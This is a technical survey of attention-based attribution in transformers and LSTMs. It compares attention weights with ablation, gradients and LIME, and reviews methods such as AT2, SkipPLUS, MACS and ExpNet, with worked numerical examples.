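Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the network's hidden states, and the classifier uses that average.

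Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out scores, which means attention ordered about two-thirds of word pairs the same way as each of the other measures. On a task that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, τ was never above 0.14. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores was more than 0.2 higher than τ between attention and either measure.

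Jain and Wallace also replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb then rose to about 0.65. This suggests that attention weights rank words better when each hidden state contains information from only one word, which is not the case in the upper layers of a transformer.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change a model's prediction by altering those weights and leaving the rest of the model as it was. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". A search found weights that put the focus on "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

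Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also manipulated the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Higher weights sometimes affected the prediction more, but in many cases gradients predicted these effects better than the attention weights did. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of input components but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to how they altered the attention weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights along with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights and searched for new ones for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs one number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that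 attention can be one explanation of a prediction even if others are possible.

They also proposed their own tests. In one, they forced the attention weights to be uniform, and the F1 score on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention for that task, so altered weights prove little there. F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706, on a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records. Retraining the model from different random starting points also changed the weights considerably for patients without diabetes, so altered weights in that group are less remarkable.

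In another test, a simpler network that sees each word without its context was given the BiLSTM's attention weights. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a whole model that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to attend differently from the original. On a dataset about anemia, however, weights from a model trained this way worked as well as the original model's (0.932 against 0.931). The learned weights therefore usually identify words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that those words caused a particular prediction.

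These results may not apply to deep transformers. In the BiLSTM, words can reach the classifier only through the single attention layer. In a transformer, information also travels along the residual connection, and changing the attention weights in one layer changes the hidden states from which later layers compute their own weights. This mixing makes it harder to predict the effect of removing a token from attention weights than it was in the 2019 experiments, but averaging over layers could also correct for errors in a single layer's weights.

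### Attention and ablation in current models

Chlenski and colleagues tested the layer average on current language models. They wanted to know whether an open model can explain a closed one, whose attention weights and hidden states are unavailable. They compared eleven models: Llama 3.1-8B, 3.1-70B, 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick; Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1-8B themselves, and extracted attention from those five.

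The main benchmark was BoolQ, which asks true-or-false questions about a passage. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts, including sentences in the instructions and the question, and recorded the change in log-odds. This gave 27,516 deletions per model. They also deleted single words in a sample of 10,000. The other benchmarks were ANLI (whether one text supports or contradicts another), WinoGrande (which of two options fills a blank) and RACE (four-choice reading questions).

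Each sentence's attention score is the layer-averaged attention from the last position, summed over the sentence's tokens. The table gives medians over pairs of models. For ANLI and RACE, the ablation columns use a generalisation of r² for more than two answers, so those values aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Attention in two models | Ablation effects in two models | Attention in one, ablation effects in another |
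|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.904 | 0.451 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.801 | 0.168 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.852 | 0.152 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.948–0.950 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.011–0.016 |
| RACE | 0.905 | 0.334 | 0.044 |

The models distributed their attention similarly, but one model's average attention explained almost none of the variation in another's ablation effects. Rollout, whose scores have little in common with the average's, did no better on BoolQ, where it explained 0.003 of the variation.

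An important limitation of this test is that it compares attention in one model with ablation in another, and the models' ablation effects agree only moderately. Among the open models, the median agreement was 0.399. Even if average attention matched one model's ablation effects exactly, it would explain only about 40% of the variation in another's, though the measured values are far below that.

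Chlenski and colleagues' summary figures all come from pairs of different models, but they also limit how well attention could do within one model. Let $r_a$ be the correlation between the attention scores of models A and B, and $r_c$ the correlation between A's attention and B's ablation effects. The correlation between B's own attention and B's ablation effects can then be at most

$$r_a r_c + \sqrt{(1-r_a^2)(1-r_c^2)}$$

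For pairs of open models, the median r² values are 0.904 and 0.005, so $r_a = 0.951$ and $r_c = 0.071$. The limit is a correlation of 0.376, or an r² of 0.14. The correlation would reach this limit only if the small part of B's attention that differs from A's lined up perfectly with B's ablation effects. Individual pairs can have a higher or lower limit, but these medians rule out a strong relationship within a typical open model.

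#### The size of an effect and its direction

Attention weights have no sign, so Chlenski and colleagues repeated the BoolQ test using only the size of each ablation effect. Average attention in one model now explained 0.199 of the variation in effect size in another model. Part of this came from the question, which received the most attention and had the largest effect when deleted. Among passage sentences, the figure was 0.136, or 0.114 after controlling for sentence length. Rollout explained 0.022.

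The layer average therefore only weakly indicates which sentences matter and gives almost no indication of which answer they support. It still came close to the best method on Llama-3.1-8B for the reading questions in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, perhaps because that test removes or keeps many high-scoring tokens together. A method can then do well by finding the relevant part of the passage, even if its scores are poorly calibrated.

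The effect of a deletion on the log-odds depends on both the size and the direction of the change in the final hidden state:

$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z\rVert \,\lVert v\rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the normalised final state, and $v$ is the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the output matrix. A deletion changes the log-odds only if it moves the state along $v$, so even a large move at right angles to $v$ has no effect on them. For passage sentences, agreement between the open models was much higher for the size of the change (0.599) than for its alignment with $v$ (0.137). The size of the change in one model explained 0.425 of the size of another's ablation effects, about three times as much as attention did.

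#### Sentence length and sinks

Longer sentences sum attention over more tokens, but controlling for length barely changed the results over all segments. Chlenski and colleagues don't discuss attention sinks. If the sink is in the first sentence of the instructions, it probably inflates the agreement between models and may obscure a relationship with ablation effects. If it is on a formatting token that belongs to no sentence, it isn't counted in the scores. The passage-only results exclude any sink at the start of the prompt, and attention still explained only 0.029 of the signed effects there.

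### Attention, gradients and perturbation in one layer

Lopardo and colleagues showed mathematically why attention and ablation can disagree even without many layers. They studied a classifier with one attention layer of $K$ heads, followed by a linear output and without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Its score for a text is

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\, W_\ell^{(i)} v_t^{(i)}$$

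where $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the weight [CLS] gives to token $t$ in head $i$, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the token's value vector and $W_\ell^{(i)}$ is the head's part of the output layer. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \alpha_t^{(i)}\Big[(W_v^{(i)})^\top (W_\ell^{(i)})^\top + \frac{W_\ell^{(i)}\big(v_t^{(i)} - \bar v^{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{d}}\,(W_k^{(i)})^\top q^{(i)}\Big]$$

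where $\bar v^{(i)}$ is the head's weighted average of value vectors and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The left-hand term describes how the token changes what the head takes from it. The other term describes how it changes the amount of attention it receives. Both are proportional to the attention weight, which explains why attention and gradients often correlate, but either can be negative.

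They then analysed LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each word's coefficient is its score. For long texts in which every word is different, the score for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_i W_\ell^{(i)}\big(\alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \alpha_{h,t}^{(i)} v_{h,t}^{(i)}\big)$$

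The subscript $h$ stands for the placeholder, whose attention weight is calculated as if the whole text were placeholders. A word that receives much attention still scores near zero if it contributes about as much as the placeholder would.

Both formulas multiply each head's weight by that head's output before averaging, while an attention map averages only the weights. Suppose two heads give "not" weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and its value vectors in those heads add −1 and 3, respectively, to the positive score per unit of weight. Its contributions are −0.6 and 0.6, which cancel. If "film" has weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and adds 1 per unit in both heads, its average contribution is 0.2. Average attention is still higher for "not" (0.4) than for "film" (0.2).

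Lopardo and colleagues found one reason to prefer the mean over the maximum. The gradient is approximately linear in the weights, so mean attention correlates with some gradient scores, while maximum attention may not. They warn that this may not hold in deeper models. Cancellation between heads, however, can occur in a model of any depth.

### Weaknesses of ablation as a yardstick

Low agreement with ablation counts against attention only if ablation measures importance well. Removing one token at a time can understate the importance of redundant words. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull, tedious film" a 98% chance of being negative. Removing one adjective lowers the chance to 97%, whichever adjective it is, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Each adjective's leave-one-out score, measured as the change in log-odds, is only 0.42, although removing both changes the log-odds by 3.89. An attention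 map that highlights both words would be right about their joint importance but would look wrong by this test.

Leave-one-out can also miss evidence when the answer depends on something the text doesn't say. Chlenski and colleagues point out that in BoolQ, the passage usually states a "true" answer in one sentence, while a "false" answer often depends on the absence of such a statement. Deleting a single sentence can't reveal that absence. When Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended strongly on one sentence, its most influential sentence was the same as GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. In the remaining cases, the two matched only 47% of the time.

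Agreement between pairs of open models on ablation effects also depended on the unit deleted, falling from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. These models gave identical results on repeated runs, so the drop isn't random noise. Deleting an instruction or the question changes the task, so it tests something different from deleting evidence.

Other reference methods don't provide a clear standard either. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares a model's activations with those for a baseline input) and two approximations of Shapley values. The comparison covered five datasets and 500 predictions from each of three training runs.

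For DistilBERT, the average Kendall's τ between rollout and these methods was between 0.05 and 0.27, but most of the reference methods agreed no better with one another. LIME and DeepLIFT had a τ of at most 0.15, and the two approximations of Shapley values had a τ between 0.04 and 0.18. The only moderate correlations, about 0.4 to 0.6, were between methods that share most of their calculations.

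Disagreement among the reference methods doesn't always explain why attention agrees poorly with them. For a BiLSTM on short film reviews, the reference methods agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, but attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.14.

Neely and colleagues also point out that comparing full rankings can exaggerate disagreement between methods. In one example, the heat maps mostly highlighted the same words, but the average τ was only 0.01 because the methods ordered the other words differently. They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition, though this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

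### Keeping the same number of words

Some ablation tests also favour methods that give higher scores overall. Soft tests treat each score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability, to avoid a hard split between important and unimportant words. The sufficiency test keeps word $i$'s embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero, while the comprehensiveness test removes it with probability $s_i$.

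Both tests measure how far the probabilities of the next token move from their original values. If $D_0$ is the distance after removing everything, the scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

where NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. With a $D_0$ of 0.8, for instance, keeping words that bring the distance down to 0.2 gives a sufficiency of 0.75.

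*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows how uneven this comparison can be. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, attention kept 17 words on average, one ablation method kept 8 and random scores kept 80. Keeping more of the review was the main reason random scores beat all but one of the other methods on sufficiency, where they scored 0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention.

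The paper's π-Soft metrics correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the following example, method A gives low scores and method B gives high ones. With a target of 0.5, the required powers are 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

| Word | A before | A after | B before | B after |
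|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| was | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| not | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| dull | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Expected words kept | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Before the correction, B is more likely to keep "not", even though it ranks "film" just as highly. Afterwards, both methods keep two words on average, and A is more likely to keep "not". The correction doesn't change how either method ranks the words. The full test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under the curve.

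The paper tested attention from the last layer, not the layer average, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Across five datasets, average sufficiency was 0.493 for attention and 0.427 for random scores in Llama, and 0.461 and 0.365 in Mistral. Average comprehensiveness was 0.768 for attention and 0.779 for random scores in Llama, and 0.507 and 0.499 in Mistral. Attention helped to find words that preserve the output, but on average it was hardly better than chance at finding words whose removal changes it. Llama's 0.768 depends heavily on BoolQ, where comprehensiveness scores were well above 1. Without BoolQ, Llama's average was 0.57 for attention and 0.50 for random scores.

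In Llama-3.1-70B, last-layer attention had the highest average sufficiency of any method, at 0.619, compared with 0.510 for random scores. Its comprehensiveness was 0.416, close to the best score of 0.420. So the weak results in the smaller models don't hold for every larger model.

Removing a word takes away its content and also changes where the model attends. To separate the two effects, the paper reports another version of the test that reuses the attention maps from the original text. Several methods still consistently outperformed raw attention, which suggests that some words with high attention weights contribute little.

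Even with the correction, setting an embedding to zero produces an input the model would never see in normal use. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, either because the models need a lot of context or because the methods misrank the most important words.

### Describing attention without claiming a cause

A layer average still accurately describes how much attention the final position gave to each position. Researchers can use it to check whether a model attends to its instructions, or to compare attention across prompts and models. If "not" has a score of 0.12, its position received 12% of the average attention. Claiming that the model answered "negative" because of "not" requires other evidence, such as whether the answer changes when the word is removed or replaced.

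Similar maps in two models are also weak evidence that the models rely on the same information. Chlenski and colleagues divided BoolQ prompts into five groups by the Qwen models' confidence. The models' average agreement on ablation effects within a prompt rose from 0.27 in the least confident group to 0.61 in the most confident, while agreement between their rollout maps stayed at about 0.96. The smallest Qwen model attended to much the same text as the larger ones, although its predictions and ablation effects were often very different.

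Attention can still help researchers decide what to ablate first. In a long document, they could start with the sentences that have the highest average attention, deleting them individually and in groups. They should also test a random sample of low-scoring sentences to see how much the map misses, because attention only weakly predicts even the size of an effect. They could also use ablation results to learn how much weight to give each head, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, instead of weighting every head and layer equally.

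## Choosing and weighting layers instead of averaging them equally

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' idea of learning from ablations treats the layer average as one setting of a more general formula. If $A^{(l,h)}_{rj}$ is the attention that the predicting position $r$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, a weighted sum over all heads gives the score

$$s_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, A^{(l,h)}_{rj}$$

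Setting every weight $\theta_{lh}$ to $1/(LH)$ gives the average over all layers. Setting the weights to $1/H$ in one layer and 0 elsewhere gives that layer's attention, averaged over its heads. Setting them to 0 in the lower half of the layers and to equal values in the upper half gives an average over the upper half. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of these weights, so a good method needs evidence for choosing them.

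### Learning the weights from ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their method AT2, short for Attribution with Attention. It uses each head's attention as a feature and finds the weights that best predict what happens when parts of the context disappear:

1. Take a prompt and one sentence of the model's response to it.
2. For each head, record the attention to each context token, averaged over the tokens of that sentence.
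3. Hide each context token with probability 1/2 by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. Record how probable the original sentence now is, and repeat this with 32 random selections.
4. Using the current weights $\theta$, compute the token scores and add up the scores of the tokens left visible in each ablation.
5. Adjust $\theta$ so that these sums correlate more closely with the log-odds of the sentence.

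The training set has 2,000 examples. All the weights start equal, so training begins at the layer average and moves away from it only where the ablation results support different weights.

Suppose a model has two heads and a context of three words. One head gives "film", "not" and "dull" weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The original sentence has a probability of 0.10 when only "film" and "dull" are visible, and 0.85 when only "not" and "dull" are. If the two heads are weighted equally, the visible words' scores sum to 0.65 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so the case with the lower probability gets the higher sum. Weighting the heads 0.1 and 0.9 instead gives sums of 0.45 and 0.84, in the same order as the probabilities.

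Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes (2,000 × 32), but it can then explain a new response without ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly compare it with a separate linear model fitted to fresh ablations for every response, which needs at least 32 passes each time to do about as well. AT2 therefore makes up for its training passes after roughly 2,000 explanations. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, offers ready-made weights for a few popular models, so users of those models can skip the training.

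AT2's training rewards only correlation, so doubling every weight doesn't change the training objective. Its scores can therefore rank the tokens in a context, but they don't estimate how far the probability would fall if a given token were removed.

### Testing AT2 against the plain average

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ after removing the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the input $X$:

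$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

If removing the top five sentences lowers the probability of a response from 0.50 to 0.05, the top-5 drop is $\log 10 = 2.30$. This measure tests only whether a method finds the most important parts.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores more broadly. It removes many random sets of tokens or sentences, predicts each result by summing the scores of what remains, and takes Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means that a method ranks every ablation correctly. AT2 has an advantage on this measure because its training objective is almost the same, so the top-$k$ drop is the more independent test.

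They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about documents, with 400 examples from each dataset. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a distilled reasoning model, to see which of its written intermediate thoughts influenced its final response. AT2 consistently beat average attention and input gradients on the two measures. It performed about as well as the linear models fitted separately to each response, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly.

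Weights learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as weights learned from the task itself, and weights learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences. This suggests that a head's usefulness is a fairly stable property of the model.

In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to shorten prompts from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on two passages among several irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asking the question again improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention did. The weights for this test came from HotpotQA's training examples.

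AT2 still inherits some weaknesses of attention. It adds up the effects of single tokens, so it can't represent two words that matter only together. Attention also contributes to the whole distribution over next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to evidence for both, and AT2 may attribute "cat" partly to the evidence for "dog". A head's weight can be negative, but it is the same for every input, so AT2 can't use a token's content to determine whether that token supports the response.

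Gradients can make each layer's weight vary with the input. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) follows an earlier method, Grad-SAM, which sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and averages the results equally over layers and heads. A layer whose attention hardly affects the chosen answer still contributes little, because its gradients are small. Computing the gradients requires a backward pass for every explanation, which AT2 avoids.

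### Where the useful heads are

In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest AT2 weights are mostly in the middle layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B they are spread more evenly across layers. No single range of layers would suit all three models. In the latter two, much of AT2's advantage probably comes from choosing among the heads within each layer, which weighting whole layers could not reproduce.

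The concentration in Phi-3.5-mini may also help explain why the plain average worked so badly there. If most useful heads are in the middle layers, an equal average gives much of its weight to layers that have few of them. But three models are too few to establish this.

A head's learned weight is also an imperfect guide to its importance. A head that puts 95% of its attention on a sink has only 5% left for the context, so it needs a larger weight to affect the scores as much as a head without a sink. If two heads have similar attention maps, training can divide the weight between them in many ways with almost the same result.

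Cohen-Wang and colleagues based their method partly on research into retrieval heads, which copy information directly from the context. The head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini that attended to the field-goal distances behaved much like one. Once such a head has copied "21" to the last position, later layers can use it without attending to its source, so the head's layer determines which attention maps show the retrieval.

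This fits Chang and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B, in which attention to the relevant tokens peaked in layer 21 and almost disappeared by the last layer. A method that uses only the last layer would miss most of this retrieval, and one that uses only the upper half would include a retrieval head in layer 21 but exclude one in layer 10.

Retrieval can also happen before the model writes the answer. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the context at every step of a response from Llama-3.1-8B. In about 98% of cases, the answer in the context stood out most clearly in their scores at a step before the model began to write it. Explaining only the answer tokens could therefore miss the step at which the model retrieved the answer.

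### Leaving out the lower layers

The best evidence for leaving layers out favours dropping the lower ones, although the mixing of token representations with depth is a reason to distrust the upper ones. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that attribution methods developed for text did badly on vision transformers that classify images, partly because of how the methods combined layers. Multiplying many small numbers can bring all the scores close to zero, and for this reason ALTI with rollout did worse than random scores on one model.

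They replaced the product with a sum. Their first method, PLUS, runs an attribution method $\mathcal{A}$ from every layer to the output and adds the results:

$$\text{PLUS} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mathcal{A}(f_l)(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the set of hidden states entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the part of the model from that layer upwards. SkipPLUS starts the same sum at the middle layer, $l = \lceil L/2 \rceil$, so for a 12-layer model it adds six maps instead of 12. It skips half of the layers, although the phrase in the paper's subtitle is "the first few layers".

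For plain attention, summing the layers' maps ranks patches in the same order as averaging them, so comparing PLUS with SkipPLUS is equivalent to comparing an average over all layers with an average over the upper half. Mehri and colleagues selected the best version of each method for a final comparison, choosing SkipPLUS for plain attention and six other methods, including DecompX and ALTI, and PLUS for three, including GlobEnc.

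The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of two models and 2,000 bone X-rays with a third. They measured how accuracy and the probability of the correct class changed as patches were removed or added in order of their scores. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall and was clearly better than ordinary DecompX. When patches were added in the largest model, EVA Large, it was not the best method but came close.

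Applying SkipPLUS to text requires care because the method treats a hidden state halfway up the stack as if it still represented the patch at its position. Some mixing between neighbouring patches may do little harm, since they often show the same object, but neighbouring words can have opposite effects, as "not" and "dull" do. In Abnar and Zuidema's small text encoder, first-layer attention matched ablation far better than attention from any other single layer, so skipping the lower half of the layers would have discarded the best single-layer map.

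The text evidence from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* is less clear. Its method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies each token's value vector by the gradient of the answer's logit and by a measure of how well the token's key matches the query, then sets negative results to zero. To get this measure, it rescales the attention scores to between 0 and 1 instead of applying a softmax. For example, scores of 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas a softmax would give the last token more than 99% of the weight. The explanation therefore keeps tokens that resemble the one the head attended to.

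Grad-ELLM adds these results over a chosen number of layers. In tests with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, 32 was not always best. The paper's explanation is that using too few layers misses useful evidence, while using too many adds irrelevant signals. That is plausible, but the scores don't show that choosing the number of layers makes the method much more faithful than last-layer attention.

| π-Soft score, average over datasets | Last-layer attention | Random | Grad-ELLM |
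|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| The same without BoolQ | 0.567 | 0.502 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.454 |
| Mistral-7B, comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness of any method in both models. In Llama, however, its lead over last-layer attention came entirely from BoolQ, and it did slightly worse on the other four datasets combined. It also did worse than last-layer attention on sufficiency in both models.

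### Rewarding tokens that receive attention throughout

Lan and colleagues keep all the layers but combine them differently. Their method, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), takes the strongest attention that any head in a layer gives to a token, adds a floor, and multiplies the results over the layers:

$$C_j = \prod_{l}\Big(\alpha \max_h A^{(l,h)}_{rj} + 1 - \alpha\Big)$$

With the standard setting of $\alpha = 0.8$, a token that gets no attention in a layer has its score multiplied by 0.2 instead of by zero. Unlike rollout, MACS never follows information through other positions. It multiplies the numbers for one token at a time, all from the predicting position's row. (In long responses, it also spreads attention to earlier response tokens evenly over the input.)

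In the following example, one head per layer gives "film" moderate attention in all three layers, while "not" gets nearly all its attention in layer 2.

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Mean | MACS, α = 0.8 | MACS, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.085 | 0.636 |
| not | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.062 | 0.651 |

The mean ranks "not" first, but MACS with its standard setting ranks "film" first. MACS penalises "not" for receiving little attention in two layers, although one strong retrieval in layer 2 may have been enough. The penalty grows with the number of layers. In a 32-layer model, a token with a weight of 0.05 in every layer would get a MACS score 74 times that of a token with 0.9 in one layer and nothing elsewhere, while its mean would be only 1.8 times as high.

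A sink also typically receives a lot of attention in every layer. In their main test, Lan and colleagues scored only the context and left out special tokens and instructions, which avoids a sink at the start of the prompt. Applied to a whole prompt, MACS might well rank the sink highest.

An evaluation on 350 reading questions measured how well each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer above the rest of the context, using the area under the precision-recall curve. MACS scored 0.601, compared with 0.565 for AttnLRP, 0.147 for rollout and 0.113 for random scores. Each figure comes from the response step where the method located the answer best, and finding that step requires knowing the answer.

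A method can locate the answer without explaining the model's output, so another test hid tokens from the model, starting with either the lowest- or the highest-scoring ones, and compared how much of the original response remained. The difference between the two orders was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for AttnLRP and 0.082 for rollout. MACS slowed the model down by 23% and AttnLRP by 53%.

These results are good for a method that uses only attention weights, but multiplying over layers may contribute little to them. When Lan and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 0.2, the score for locating answers hardly changed, at 0.599. With a floor this high, the product behaves much like a sum, and in the example above it ranks the words in the same order as the mean.

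Replacing the maximum over heads with the mean lowered the score to 0.570. The mean version probably approximates the layer average, which was not among the baselines. Averaged over heads, most weights in a long context are far below 0.1, and for such small numbers the product again ranks tokens almost as a sum does. If so, the layer average would locate answers about as well as AttnLRP and far better than rollout, and most of the advantage of MACS over the layer average would come from how MACS combines heads.

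### Learning from the last layer alone

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses a single layer and learns how to combine its heads. For each token, its method, ExpNet, takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from [CLS] to the token and one from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these weights into a probability that the token is important.

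Unlike AT2, ExpNet learns to predict which words people or a language model marked as reasons for a label, so its scores measure plausibility. Mihaila used three tasks, sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain), training ExpNet on two at a time and testing it on the third. People had marked the words in all three test sets. The table shows F1 scores.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
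|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention, heads averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, attention from [CLS] only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, attention to [CLS] only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet beat all the other explanation methods on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it somewhat. ExpNet can vary the number of words it marks from text to text, while the other methods had to use a number fixed for each dataset. When Mihaila compared rankings instead, some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain.

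The last row shows that attention can agree with people's judgments without influencing the model. The attention other tokens give to [CLS] in BERT's top layer can't affect the prediction, yet this attention alone gave the best result on HateXplain. Even if offensive words directly influence the classification, as Mihaila suggests, they can't do so through these weights. The weights are more likely a by-product of information already in the tokens' hidden states. The experiments also don't compare the last layer with any other, so they give no reason to prefer it.

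### Best layers by task and the risk of choosing them on test data

The best layers for attention vary at least as much as the best layers for reading hidden states. Eggen and colleagues also cite Vig and Belinkov's result for grammar.

| Purpose | Model | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ablation effects (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Phi-3.5-mini | Middle |
| Predicting ablation effects (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Spread through the stack |
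| Finding patches that determine an image's class (Mehri and colleagues) | Three vision transformers | Upper half |
| Finding the word that determines verb number (Abnar and Zuidema) | Six-layer text encoder | First |
| Attending to task-relevant tokens (Chang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Around layer 21 of 32 |
| Matching grammatical relations (Vig and Belinkov) | A language model | Middle |

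The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The vision models in the table are classifiers, whereas a model that answers questions about images also passes the patches through a language model. The upper half of the language model's layers may not be the best place to look for the relevant part of an image.

Without a general rule for choosing a layer, one can test several and keep the best, but its score will be too high if it comes from the same data used to choose it. Suppose 32 layers all have a true correlation of 0.30 with ablation effects, and a test on 100 sentences measures each correlation with a standard error of 0.025. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring layer would show a correlation of about 0.35 on average. Errors are usually correlated across layers, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

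Grad-ELLM is an example of this risk. Its number of layers was chosen separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures as in the main results, and the paper mentions no separate data for the choice. The other methods had no comparable setting tuned. The effect may be small because there were only five options, but Grad-ELLM's lead on Mistral was also small, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.520 against DeepLIFT's 0.517.

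A fixed rule such as skipping the lower half leaves less room for this kind of error than choosing a new number for every dataset. AT2 has far more weights to fit, but it learns them from training examples and is tested on others. Its general version is trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing, which is a harder test. Anyone choosing layers by hand can likewise pick them on one set of prompts, then run the ablations for that choice on new prompts, with the plain layer average as a baseline.
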